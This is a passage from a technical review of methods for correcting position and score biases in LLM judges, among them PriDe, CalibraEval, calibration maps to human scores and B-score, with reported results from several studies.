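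PriDe reuses one estimate of the preference b, so it works only if b is about the same for every pair, whereas averaging both orders works even if b varies. For example, if b is +2 for half the pairs and −2 for the other half, b averages zero across pairs and PriDe corrects nothing, while averaging both orders corrects every pair.

Some judges come close to this case. When the summaries came before the article, GPT-OSS-120b's flips favoured the first and second positions about equally, so no single shift could remove many of them. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports the opposite extreme in another test of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second answer in both orders on 794 pairs and the first answer in both orders on only one, so a single shift could correct much more. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the counts were 68 and 38.

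Small changes to the prompt can also reverse the preference. When the summaries came before the article, DeepSeek-V3.1's flips favoured the second summary 3.6 times as often as the first. When the article came first, they favoured the first summary 52 times as often as the second. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A developer who moved the article but still corrected for the stored preference would therefore make the bias worse.

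### CalibraEval: fit a curve instead

CalibraEval drops PriDe's assumption that preference and support multiply. It fits a curve, g, that converts the observed probability of "A" into a corrected one. A pair has four possible arrangements of answers, letters and positions:

| Shown first | Shown second | Observed probability of "A" |
|---|---|---|
| A: X | B: Y | s₀ |
| B: Y | A: X | s₁ |
| A: Y | B: X | s₂ |
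| B: X | A: Y | Not used |

In the first two rows "A" stands for X, so its corrected probabilities should be equal. In the third row "A" stands for Y, so its corrected probability should be one minus the first row's. The fourth row would only repeat these conditions with X and Y exchanged. *CalibraEval* describes the change from the first row to the third as swapping the letters, but the answers also change places, as in an ordinary swap.

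The method looks for the curve that makes this sum, added up over all the estimation pairs, as small as possible:

[g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1]² + [g(s₀) − g(s₁)]² − λ[g(s₀) − g(s₂)]²

The first term penalises a judge that favours "A" whichever answer it labels. In the worked pair, s₀ is 0.80 and s₂ is 0.60, so the penalty without correction is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. The second term penalises any change in the probability of "A" when X keeps its letter but moves to the other position.

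A curve that converts every probability to 0.5 would reduce these two terms to zero, but the judge would then never prefer X or Y. The last term prevents this by rewarding a gap between the corrected probabilities of X and Y. Its weight, λ, is 0.5 in the experiments.

The last term also favours more extreme corrected values, even when the judge has given no more evidence for X. Suppose s₁ is 0.80 as well. Correcting 0.80 to 0.62 and 0.60 to 0.38 makes the first two terms zero and the total −0.03. Correcting them to 0.90 and 0.10 also makes the first two terms zero, but lowers the total to −0.32. A developer therefore shouldn't read the corrected values as calibrated probabilities.

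To narrow the choice of curves, CalibraEval requires that a higher observed probability never gets a lower corrected one. It sorts all the observed probabilities from the estimation pairs, adds 0 and 1 at the ends, and attaches an adjustable number dᵢ to each. The corrected value at point k is

g(zₖ) = (sum of exp(dᵢ) up to point k) / (sum of exp(dᵢ) over all points)

Every exponential is positive, so the curve always rises from one point to the next. The method adjusts the numbers step by step to reduce the objective. To get values between the points, it then fits a line that never falls.

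Because the curve only rises, the corrected verdict is "A" whenever the observed probability is above a certain threshold. For two options, CalibraEval therefore only moves the threshold, like PriDe and the probe methods, though it may choose a better one.

### What CalibraEval achieved

*CalibraEval* tests six judges on three sets of answer pairs: RewardBench (2,985 pairs), MTBench (3,355) and PreferenceBench (1,998). The first table shows the average kappa, which measures agreement between arrangements beyond chance. "Instruction" means telling the judge to ignore order, length and option letters.

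| Judge | Uncorrected | Instruction | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.311 | 0.252 | 0.253 | 0.332 | 0.374 | 0.392 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.236 | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.266 | 0.237 | 0.276 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.287 | 0.159 | 0.111 | 0.299 | 0.302 | 0.357 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.775 | 0.763 | 0.727 | 0.684 | 0.779 | 0.800 |
| ChatGPT | 0.407 | 0.350 | 0.365 | 0.333 | 0.440 | 0.458 |
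| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.776 | 0.754 | 0.721 | 0.775 | 0.785 |

Contextual calibration lowered the average for all six judges. On RewardBench, it reduced Qwen-14B's kappa from 0.197 to −0.016, which is slightly worse than chance. The method measures a judge's position preference by having it compare two empty answers, but this preference can evidently differ from the one it shows between real answers.

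The instruction lowered consistency for five of the six judges. A similar instruction had also failed in the study that introduced PriDe, where telling GPT-3.5-Turbo that the options were in random order raised its spread in recall (RStd) on exam questions from 5.5 to 6.1 points and lowered its accuracy from 67.2% to 66.3%. Asking a model to be fair takes little effort, but a developer should check the flip rate before keeping the request in the prompt.

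CalibraEval had the highest average for every judge. It also had the highest accuracy and the lowest RStd, again averaged over the three sets:

| Judge | Accuracy, uncorrected | PriDe | CalibraEval | RStd, uncorrected | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72.10% | 73.47% | 74.24% | 11.60 | 7.83 | 5.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.03% | 70.46% | 71.20% | 13.10 | 12.01 | 6.58 |
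| Qwen-14B | 69.81% | 70.98% | 72.26% | 13.62 | 9.28 | 4.70 |
| Qwen-72B | 86.21% | 86.25% | 86.67% | 4.10 | 3.78 | 2.21 |
| ChatGPT | 74.70% | 74.97% | 75.36% | 9.16 | 6.02 | 4.51 |
| GPT-4o | 87.35% | 87.32% | 87.44% | 3.49 | 3.60 | 2.87 |

The accuracy gains are modest, and they are smaller for stronger judges. GPT-4o, the strongest judge, gained 0.09 percentage points, or about one more correct verdict in a thousand. PriDe slightly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy and consistency.

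Both swap terms in the objective contributed. On RewardBench, ChatGPT's kappa rose from 0.201 to 0.268 with the letter term alone, to 0.274 with the position term alone and to 0.320 with both. Worked examples in the prompt made the judges more consistent but reduced the benefit of both PriDe and CalibraEval, perhaps because the examples introduced their own biases.

The experiment favours CalibraEval in one respect. Both CalibraEval and PriDe estimated their corrections from the whole test set, without its labels. On RewardBench, CalibraEval's curve therefore had about 9,000 adjustable numbers, which the method tuned to make those same pairs consistent. As a result, the kappas may overstate how consistent the judge would be on new pairs. This is less of a concern for ChatGPT, which kept more than 85% of the improvement when CalibraEval fitted the curve to only 10% of the pairs.

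CalibraEval did worse than PriDe in a later test with small estimation sets. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran both methods on Llama-3.1-8B as baselines for a training method. On PreferenceBench, PriDe raised accuracy from 60.8% to 81.6%, and CalibraEval raised it to 70.4%. On RewardBench, PriDe raised accuracy from 60.5% to 65.1%, and CalibraEval only to 60.7%. CalibraEval's curve has many free parameters, so it may need more pairs than PriDe's single constant, but results from one model can't confirm this.

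*CalibraEval* also doesn't compare its method with averaging both orders, the most obvious baseline. Fitting the curve on the full test set takes three judgements of every pair. Averaging takes two and removes every flip, since the combined verdict is the same whichever order comes first. The results make a good case for CalibraEval over the other corrections in the table, but they don't show that it beats averaging.

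### Does consistency make verdicts correct?

*CalibraEval* reports that a lower RStd often went with higher accuracy and suggests that removing the bias lets judges perform better. The argument rests on the safe premise that swapping two answers doesn't change which is better, but it doesn't cover ties. Human raters called 780 of MTBench's 3,355 pairs ties, and if two answers are equally good, a flip between them isn't a mistake about quality.

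If one answer is better, a flip does mean an error in one of the two orders, but it doesn't follow that removing flips removes errors. Making the two verdicts agree can produce two right ones or two wrong ones. If a share F of pairs flip and the combined verdict is right on a share r of those, then

change in accuracy = F × (r − ½)

If swapping flips the verdict on 40% of pairs, accuracy rises by 8 points when the combined verdict is right on 70% of those pairs. Accuracy stays the same if the combined verdict is right on half of them and falls if it is right on fewer. The gain depends on whether the judge's content preference still favours the better answer in the pairs where it was too weak to overcome the bias.

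Consistency and accuracy can move in opposite directions. On RewardBench, contextual calibration raised ChatGPT's kappa from 0.201 to 0.243 while its accuracy fell from 65.27% to 64.89%. Likewise, Ok and colleagues' gain from combining two orders came with more questions that models got wrong in every order.

Consistent verdicts are not necessarily correct, as the judge that always picks the longer answer shows. Zheng and colleagues found a more realistic case on JudgeBench, where each pair has an objectively better answer. After correction with PriDe, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same verdict in both orders on 16.2% of the pairs, and that verdict was correct on only 7.2% of all pairs. Its consistent verdicts were therefore right 44% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

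A high flip rate is a good reason to reject a judge, but a low one isn't enough to trust it. Cai and colleagues therefore treat agreement with people as a separate problem. After removing each judge's position preference, they use a limited number of human comparisons to adjust what remains.

### Cost in judge calls

The table gives the number of calls needed to judge 1,000 pairs. Methods that need an estimation set use 100 of those pairs unless the table lists a different number.

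| Method | Calls |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected, or with a debiasing instruction | 1,000 |
| Contextual calibration with one probe | 1,001 |
| PriDe | 1,100 |
| CalibraEval | 1,200 |
| Both orders, averaged or called ties | 2,000 |
| CalibraEval fitted on all pairs | 3,000 |
| Three samples in each order | 6,000 |

PriDe and CalibraEval take little compute only if the judge returns token probabilities. GPT-3.5-Turbo didn't, so the PriDe experiments sampled 100 replies to estimate each set of probabilities. At that rate, correcting 1,000 pairs would take 110,000 replies. For a closed judge that returns only verdicts, judging each pair in both orders is the practical choice, even though pairs whose verdict changes with the order end up as ties.

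PriDe is a sensible first attempt when token probabilities are available and there are thousands of pairs to judge. The sampled pairs also help check its main assumption, since each one gives its own estimate of b. If those estimates vary widely, particularly if many have opposite signs, the developer should judge every pair in both orders.

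## Correcting scores on a rating scale

Swapping the order of answers can't correct a judge that rates one answer at a time, so other methods are needed. Such a judge may favour certain scores regardless of the answer, which is called score bias. It may also rate more harshly or leniently than people do, for example by giving a 3 wherever a human rater would give a 4.

A judge that always scores one point too low still puts the answers in the right order, and adding a point to each score corrects the error. This correction needs only the judge's printed scores and some human scores to compare them with. Score bias, such as giving nearly every answer a 4, is a worse problem because the printed scores no longer show which answers are better. Correcting it requires the probabilities the judge assigned to each possible score, or repeated samples.

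### Why the weighted score inherits score bias

The probability-weighted score recovers some of what the printed number hides, but a preference for one number distorts the probabilities that go into it. Suppose a preference for "4" multiplies that number's probability by eight before rescaling:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer, no bias | 5% | 10% | 25% | 30% | 30% | 3.7 |
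| Better answer, biased | 2% | 3% | 8% | 77% | 10% | 3.9 |
| Worse answer, no bias | 30% | 30% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 2.3 |
| Worse answer, biased | 18% | 18% | 15% | 47% | 3% | 3.0 |

The biased judge prints a 4 for both answers. The weighted scores still differ, but the gap has shrunk from 1.4 points to 0.9.

Score bias can reverse the order of two weighted scores. If the judge gives one answer a 5 with 55% probability and a 3 with 45%, its weighted score is 4.1, just above the 4.0 of an answer that is certain to get a 4. An eightfold preference for "3" lowers the first score to 3.3 and leaves the second at 4.0. Removing score bias can therefore improve a judge's ranking of answers, which correcting for harshness cannot do.

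### Alignment training and three remedies

Score bias seems to come partly from alignment training, which teaches a raw language model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters before and after this training. The models rated translations, grammar corrections and the difficulty of words from 0 to 9, and the team averaged ten sampled scores per item. The scores were spread out before alignment but often clustered around 8 afterwards.

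The team measured this clustering with kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and large when nearly all scores are the same and a few are far from the rest. For translations from English to German, the human scores had a kurtosis of 1.5. Training raised the kurtosis of Gemma's scores from 0.3 to 128 and of Mistral's from 0.4 to 53. Kurtosis rose in all 12 tests on grammar corrections but in only 15 of the 28 on translations, and Gemma and Mistral accounted for 12 of those 15.

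Trained models were still the better judges. Their scores correlated more strongly with human scores in 24 of the 28 translation tests, and Gemma accounted for all four exceptions. The untrained models spread their scores widely, probably because they followed the instructions poorly and scored almost at random, so low kurtosis alone doesn't mean that a judge is good.

Sato and colleagues tried three remedies on the trained models. The first was to raise the temperature, which flattens the probabilities before the model samples a score and so weakens the judge's evidence along with its bias. This spread the scores out, but their correlation with human scores was highest at each model's default temperature.

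The second remedy, distribution calibration, gives less weight to numbers that the judge uses too often. For sampled scores *y*₁ to *y*ₙ of one item, the corrected score is

ŷ = Σ wᵢ yᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to q(yᵢ) / p(yᵢ)

Here p(y) is how often the judge gives score y, estimated from 1,000 samples, and q(y) is how often people give it, estimated from a smooth curve fitted to human scores. Suppose the judge gives an 8 three times as often as people do, and a 6 equally often. If its ten samples for a translation are five 8s and five 6s, each 8 counts a third as much as each 6, and the average falls from 7 to 6.5. But if all ten samples are 8, the average stays at 8 whatever the weights, so the method cannot correct the items where the bias is strongest.

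On English-to-German translations, distribution calibration lowered the kurtosis of all four models' scores but made two of the models less accurate. The result was worse for Llama on grammar corrections, where its correlation with human scores fell from 0.18 to 0.02, even though the drop in kurtosis from 3.5 to 1.0 looked like a success.

The third remedy was to change the scale in the prompt. On grammar corrections, changing the scale from 0–9 to 1–5 lowered kurtosis for all four models. Correlation rose by 0.02 to 0.08 for three of them and fell by 0.02 for Qwen. For Gemma's ratings of German translations, a scale of 1 to 100 worked best, raising the correlation from 0.08 to 0.14. Sato and colleagues consider this the most promising of the three remedies, but the best scale varies by model and task, and finding the best one requires human scores.

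*Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) also found that ratings depend heavily on the scale, and that models from the same family have similar biases. Contrastive decoding uses one model's predictions to cancel the bias it shares with another. This raised the rank correlation with human scores by up to 11.7% in relative terms, averaged over different scales. The method may also cancel sound judgement that both models share.

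### Asking the judge for random numbers

*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* builds a correction on its random-number test. A model with no favourite number should choose every number equally often when asked for a random one. The method has five steps:

1. Have ChatGPT write 100 versions of a request for a random whole number within the rating scale, and keep the ten whose wording the judge finds most predictable.
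2. Read the judge's probability for each number, rescale so that they add up to 1, and average over the ten requests. Call the result P_random(y).
3. Compare it with U(y), an equal probability for every number: B(y) = log U(y) − log P_random(y).
4. When the judge rates a text, add this term to the logit l(y) of each number, multiplied by a strength λ, and turn the sums l(y) + λ · B(y) back into probabilities.
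5. Calculate the weighted score from the new probabilities.

Suppose a judge is asked for a random number from 1 to 5 and gives "5" a probability of 60% and each other number 10%. B is then log(0.2/0.6) = −1.10 for "5" and log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 for each other number. If λ is 1, the correction divides the probability of "5" by six relative to the others. If the judge rates an answer 5 with probability 60%, 4 with 30% and 3 with 10%, the corrected probabilities are 20%, 60% and 20%, and the weighted score falls from 4.5 to 4.0.

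U(y) is the same for every number, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The method is therefore contextual calibration with a request for a random number in place of "N/A", plus an adjustable strength, λ. Choosing λ requires human scores. The experiments tested values from 0.1 to 1.0, using 208 to 1,500 scored items per task.

The paper tests five open judges: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-7B. They rated the helpfulness of chatbot answers (HelpSteer2), the coherence of summaries (SummEval), and the similarity and relatedness of sentence pairs. In a second version of the method, the instructions for the rating task come before the request for a random number. The table gives the rank correlation with human scores, averaged over the five judges:

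| Task | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Distribution calibration | Random numbers | Random numbers after task instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.130 | 0.156 | 0.127 | 0.144 | 0.138 |
| Coherence | 0.344 | 0.368 | 0.322 | 0.350 | 0.380 |
| Similarity | 0.619 | 0.681 | 0.610 | 0.650 | 0.715 |
| Relatedness | 0.563 | 0.628 | 0.558 | 0.581 | 0.617 |

Contextual calibration was best on two tasks, and the second version of the random-number method was best on the other two. The large gain on similarity came mostly from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The other four judges had an average correlation of 0.755 without correction, 0.773 with contextual calibration and 0.776 with the second version. Contextual calibration also had the lower squared error on both sentence tasks, and it doesn't need human scores to set a strength.

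The strength λ can be hard to choose. When the search allowed values up to 10, the second version's average on coherence fell from 0.380 to 0.314, because the value that worked best on the tuning items often worked badly on the rest.

### Is a bias in random numbers a bias in ratings?

The method assumes that a model favours the same numbers when it rates a text as when it picks a random number. The HelpSteer2 results contradict this. Four of the five judges gave most answers a 3 on the scale from 0 to 4, while the most common human score was 4. But when asked for random numbers, the judges seldom chose 3, so the correction raised the probability of 3, which they were already overusing.

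The measured preference also changed considerably when the task instructions came first. This is a reason to prefer the second version, but it also shows that a model's preferred numbers depend on the prompt, so a developer cannot measure them just once. Asking for a random number may also introduce other preferences, such as one for numbers that look random.

A more direct test keeps the rating task and reverses the scale. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) told judges that 1 meant excellent and 5 very poor, then subtracted each rating from 6 to convert it back. If a judge follows the descriptions, its converted ratings should agree with its ratings on the normal scale. Because judges also vary between repeated runs, the team measured how much lower this agreement was than the agreement between two runs on the normal scale.

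On summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own rating 97.7% of the time but kept it after the reversal only 80.8% of the time, a drop of 17 points. GPT-5.4 kept its rating at a similar rate after the reversal, 81.9%, but dropped only about 4 points because it repeated itself less often without the reversal. Agreement dropped in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks.

Some of the drop under reversal may come from judges misreading an unusual scale. Reversal also can't detect a preference for 3, because 6 − 3 is 3 and a judge that rated everything 3 would therefore agree with itself perfectly.

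For the same reason, averaging the two directions doesn't remove a preference for a number. If a judge always outputs "4", its normal rating is 4 and its reversed rating converts to 2, so every item averages 3. Averaging a normal and a reversed rating raised accuracy over a single rating in 17 of 21 tests, but a second rating in the same direction also helps by reducing noise. Kim and colleagues compared the mixed pair with a pair of normal ratings and a pair of reversed ones, using four open judges. The mixed pair wasn't clearly better than both in any of 20 tests.

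Even the layout of the rubric affects the scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o changed 23.6% of its scores on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 model answers, when the rubric listed the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of 1 up to 5. GPT-4o changed 18.2% of its scores when letter grades replaced the numbers. Some of these changes are probably noise, because the paper compared single runs. Still, a developer should estimate score bias with the exact scale and rubric that the judge will use.

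### Maps from judge scores to human scores

To correct a judge's harshness, a developer collects human scores for some answers the judge has also scored, fits a map from the judge's scores to the human scores, and applies it to the judge's new scores.

van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, fitted such a map on 29 tasks for Claude 3 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B, usually with 100 labelled examples per task. They put the judge's scores in a table Z, with one row per answer and a 1 in the column of the score it received, and the human scores in a similar table Y. The map is

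Ŵ = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀY

This λ only keeps the calculation stable, and at 10⁻⁶ it has almost no effect. Each entry of Ŵ is then the share of answers with a given judge score that received a given human score. The method picks the largest share, so it replaces each judge score with the human score that most often went with it.

The paper reports that agreement with people rose by 142% on average. That figure is misleading because it comes mostly from a few tasks with very low initial agreement. Claude's agreement rose from 4.5% to 79.7% on the fluency of summaries and from 5.6% to 79.9% on classifying replies to medical questions. These two tasks account for nearly 90% of Claude's average relative gain. Its median gain over the 29 tasks was 4.9 percentage points.

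Some of the largest gains may not reflect any judgement. The three models went from between 2.6% and 4.5% to about 80% on fluency, and from between 21% and 43% to about 85% on the risk level of medical questions. This would happen if the map sent nearly every judge score to the most common human score. The results table has no row for always guessing that score, so we can't rule this out. But the map also made a useful correction on the medical replies. It learned to translate the models' "non-serious" into "not medical", the label a nurse had given many of those replies.

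A lookup table can also reverse the order of scores, for example by turning a 2 into a 4 while leaving a 3 unchanged. Isotonic regression prevents this by fitting the curve that comes closest to the human scores without falling as the judge's score rises. If the human scores average 2.6 for answers that the judge rated 2 but 2.4 for an equal number that it rated 3, both ratings become 2.5. According to *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), this exactly preserves the mean human score of the labelled examples, which helps when correcting only an average.

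*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) uses isotonic regression to correct a jury of three judge models that scored more strictly than a panel of medical experts. It fits a separate correction for each judge and each of four scores, using 330 expert evaluations. The corrected scores matched the experts' on average, but the fitting guarantees this, so it isn't evidence that the correction works on new cases. The gap between the best and worst judged models also shrank, from 29% to 13%. The judges may have exaggerated the differences between models, but this kind of correction also shrinks differences between scores whenever the judge is noisy.

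*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) instead uses ordinal logistic regression, which assumes that a continuous opinion lies behind each rating and estimates the cut-off points at which human raters move from one score to the next. The step from 1 to 2 therefore doesn't have to be as large as the step from 4 to 5.

### The mean, the item and the distribution

Morandi separates three goals for a map. It can make the average score match the human average, bring each item's score close to its human score, or give the scores the same distribution as human scores. A single map often cannot be best at all three. Suppose human scores follow a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the judge's scores do too, and the correlation between them is 0.5:

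| Map | Average score | Mean squared error | Share scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every answer a 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Best line: 1.5 + 0.5 × judge score | 3 | 0.75 | 2% |
| Match the human distribution | 3 | 1.00 | 16% |

All three maps get the average right, even the one that doesn't use the judge's scores. The line has the lowest error per item because it pulls uncertain scores towards the mean. But it gives only 2% of answers a score of 4 or more, while humans give 16% of them such a score, so a developer who used the line with a pass mark of 4 would fail nearly every answer. Matching the distribution gets the pass rate right, but its error per item is as large as that from giving every answer a 3.

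When each item has a single score, matching distributions keeps the scores in order, so it can't send a low judge score to a high corrected one, as Morandi warns it can. The method's errors come from treating the judge's noise as real differences between answers. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues' rescaling to the human distribution raised the average error on summaries.

Fitting a line or isotonic curve suits decisions about single answers, while matching the distribution of human scores suits pass rates and percentiles. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) combines the two approaches. It fits a regression that predicts the human score from several of the judge's ratings, then stretches the predictions to match the human distribution, which restores the spread that the regression removed.

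### Which map works best

Morandi's comparison of a line with a neural network covered all three goals. The line, α + β × judge score, is a hierarchical model, which pulls each rubric's α and β towards the average over all rubrics. A new rubric with only five labelled answers can then use information from the others, although the experiment covered one rubric and didn't test this. A slope β near zero means that the judge's scores hardly follow the human ones, so rescaling them won't help. The neural network method, neural score transport, moves each score along the scale in small steps, and the network sets the direction and speed at each point.

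Both maps reduced an average gap of 0.71 points to less than 0.08. Morandi compared the distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. The line did better with 100 labelled examples (0.031 against 0.058 for the network), and the network did better with 1,500 (0.026 against 0.037 for the line). But these were single runs. When Morandi repeated the line's test 50 times with new random draws, its divergence with 100 examples averaged 0.060. Morandi did not repeat the network's test in this way, so the line's advantage with few labels is uncertain.

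The network's advantage with many labels came partly from the experiment's design, because Morandi generated the artificial judge's scores from GPT-4's ratings with a formula containing a curve that no straight line can fit. The experiment shows that a network can learn such a curve from 1,500 examples, but not whether real judges' scores follow one.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 methods on real judges (GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B) and human scores from five datasets. Their preferred method, quantile matching, matches the distribution:

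g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

F_J(j) is the share of the judge's scores that are j or lower, and F_H⁻¹ finds the human score at the same point in the human distribution. Suppose 40% of the judge's scores are 3 or lower, while 25% of human scores are 3 or lower and 60% are 4 or lower. A 3 from the judge then becomes a 4. The table shows the medians over all tests on answers held back from the fitting, with the first row worked out from the reported improvements:

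| Method | Average error per item | Distance between distributions | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | about 0.77 | about 0.36 | about 42% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Average of the nearest labelled examples | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% |
| Line fitted to the human distribution | 0.67 | 0.32 | 47% |

Quantile matching came closer to the human distribution than the nearest-example method, and its error per item was only 0.01 points higher. Matching the distribution therefore conflicted with accuracy per item much less than in the bell-curve example, perhaps because these scales have only five values and the measure here is absolute rather than squared error. A version that uses the judge's whole probability distribution instead of one printed score reduced the distance between distributions from 0.26 to 0.24 and left the error per item at 0.53.

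The maps needed few labels. For methods fitted in one go, using the whole labelled pool instead of a tenth of it lowered the error by only 4.3%. The type of task mattered more than the number of labels. All the methods did poorly on BiGGen Bench, where each question has its own rubric, so a 3 on one question may not mean the same as a 3 on another. Subasic and colleagues recommend fitting a separate map for each rubric or quality being rated.

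The median rank correlation with human scores was 0.49 both before and after correction, so the maps changed the scale of the scores without making the judges better at telling good answers from bad ones. Correction also brought the average error of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller and cheaper judge, within 0.023 points of GPT-5's, closing 84% of the original gap. A developer who only needs scores on the human scale could reasonably switch to the smaller model, but one who uses the judge to rank answers should compare the two models' rank correlations first.

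## Showing the judge its own earlier answers

The corrections described so far use a judge's response history outside the model. For example, a developer can average past log-probabilities, subtract the result and check the arithmetic. Another approach puts the history in the prompt and relies on the model to correct itself. The developer then doesn't need to estimate a bias, but can't control how the model uses its earlier answers. The model may balance them, repeat them or be swayed by them.

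### B-score

When GPT-4o had to generate a random digit from 0 to 9, it answered 7 about 70% of the time. When it got the same request repeatedly in one conversation, with its earlier answers in view, it gave each digit about 10% of the time. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, turn this difference into a measure of bias. For an answer *a*,

B-score(a) = P_single(a) − P_multi(a)

P_single is the share of 30 separate queries in which the model gives answer *a*. P_multi is the same share over 30 turns of one conversation that keeps repeating the question. The score is P_single − P_multi, which for the digit 7 is about 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. In the paper's interpretation, a high score indicates bias, and a score near zero indicates that the model either has no bias or truly prefers the answer. The method needs neither labels nor token probabilities, so it also works with closed models.

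The team tested eight models from the GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1 and Command R families on 36 questions. Each of nine topics had four questions: one asked for a preference, one for a random choice, one for an easy fact and one for a hard fact. For digits, the easy question was which one is the only even prime, and the hard one was the 50th decimal digit of pi. The team shuffled the options each time and repeated the whole procedure ten times. For GPT-4o, the average share of the most frequent answer changed as follows:

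| Question | Separate queries | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Preference | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Hard fact | 0.68 | 0.39 |

On easy facts, the share stayed high in both settings. Across all eight models, the most frequent answer had an average B-score of 0.41 on random choices and 0.27 on preferences. None of the questions asked a model to judge an answer, and judges don't normally have to choose at random, so the large drop in the first row is weak evidence about judging.

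### Preferences, stable errors and variety

In a simulated election between Trump and Biden, GPT-4o consistently voted for Biden both in separate queries and within a conversation, so his B-score was 0. Vo and colleagues take this as a genuine opinion. When the prompt asked for a random choice between the two names, GPT-4o favoured Biden in separate queries but chose each about equally often within a conversation. The score can therefore show whether a model keeps or drops a leaning when it sees its earlier answers. But a judge's most harmful biases may be the ones it keeps. A judge that always picks the longer answer would do so in all 30 turns, and its verdicts would have a B-score of 0, as a perfect judge's would.

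For questions with a right answer, a B-score of zero likewise shows only that the answer is stable. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that asking a question again almost never corrected a wrong answer. Telling the model the right answer often did, but telling it a plausible wrong answer also made it abandon many right ones. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) gives some support for treating instability as a warning sign. When users pushed back, models changed up to 50% of their initially wrong answers by the fourth turn, compared with about 10% of initially right ones. However, B-score only repeats the question, without pushing back.

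A high score is also ambiguous, because a model may treat repeated questions as a request for variety. Someone who asks for a random digit 30 times probably wants a varied list, so evening out the digits is a sensible response. The paper's explanation fits this reading. When asked for 100 draws from a uniform distribution in a single reply, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini produced nearly equal counts of each digit. Both can balance a list in their context, but GPT-4o still favours 7 when each query is separate.

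If a model spreads its answers evenly over *K* options in a conversation, P_multi is 1/*K* whichever option it would otherwise favour. The B-score is then P_single − 1/*K*, so the conversation adds no information. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers every time in separate queries but alternates between them in a conversation. Its correct verdict would have a B-score of 0.5 and look biased.

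Some models instead repeat their earlier outputs. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models working as agents tended to repeat a tool call that had just failed. When the same call failed a second time, the log-probability of repeating it rose by a further 3.33, making another repeat about 28 times as likely. Telling the models not to repeat the call made repetition slightly more likely. A judge that repeats itself like this would keep giving a biased answer throughout the conversation, so its B-score would not reveal the bias.

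### Deciding which answers to accept

Vo and colleagues also used B-score as a second check on answers. An answer must first pass a threshold on its share in separate queries, its share in the conversation or the model's stated confidence. The second check rejects it if its B-score is too high. On the random, easy and hard questions, adding this check raised the share of correct decisions by an average of 9.3 percentage points.

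Part of this gain follows from how the team scored questions that asked for a random choice. These questions have no right answer, so rejecting an answer counted as correct whenever the model gave that answer more often than chance in separate queries. But a first check based on how often the model gives an answer accepts the frequent ones, which it should reject on these questions. A rule that rejected frequent answers would have solved the problem without any conversation.

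Results on three standard sets of questions with known answers (CSQA, MMLU and HLE) are more informative. The table shows the average share of correct decisions to accept or reject an answer:

| Model | Share in separate queries | B-score alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 78.4% | 70.6% | 79.2% |
| Command R+ | 78.7% | 65.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.1% | 68.8% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.2% | 73.0% | 81.5% |

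B-score alone scored 8 to 14 points lower than the answer's share across separate queries, and adding it to that share gained less than a point. The paper gives the average gain on these sets as 2.9 points in one place and 4.8 in another. Nearly all of that gain comes from cases where the first check was the model's stated confidence. The team chose the thresholds using known answers and describes no separate tuning set, so even the small gains in the table may be overstated. A developer could skip the conversation and get nearly the same results from the 30 separate queries.

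### Verdicts on other items

Conversations with a judge more often contain its verdicts on other items, because developers batch items to save money. In May 2026, a researcher published an experiment on whether earlier verdicts change later ones. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about 63 items, such as whether some code was ready for production or whether a comment was appropriate. Each model judged each item ten times alone and ten times after each kind of history. The histories contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgements and were mostly positive, mostly negative or evenly mixed.

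The judge's majority verdict on an item changed in 15.3% of 8,387 comparisons between judging it with a history of earlier judgements and judging it alone. Noise probably explains only a small part of this, since repeated judgements of an item alone were 96.9% consistent on average. Five earlier judgements had about as much effect as 50. The net change was larger on items where the judge was very uncertain without a history (13.5 percentage points) than on items where it always gave the same verdict (4.1). It was also larger for GPT-4.1 Nano (12.0 points) than for the more capable GPT-5.2 (3.8).

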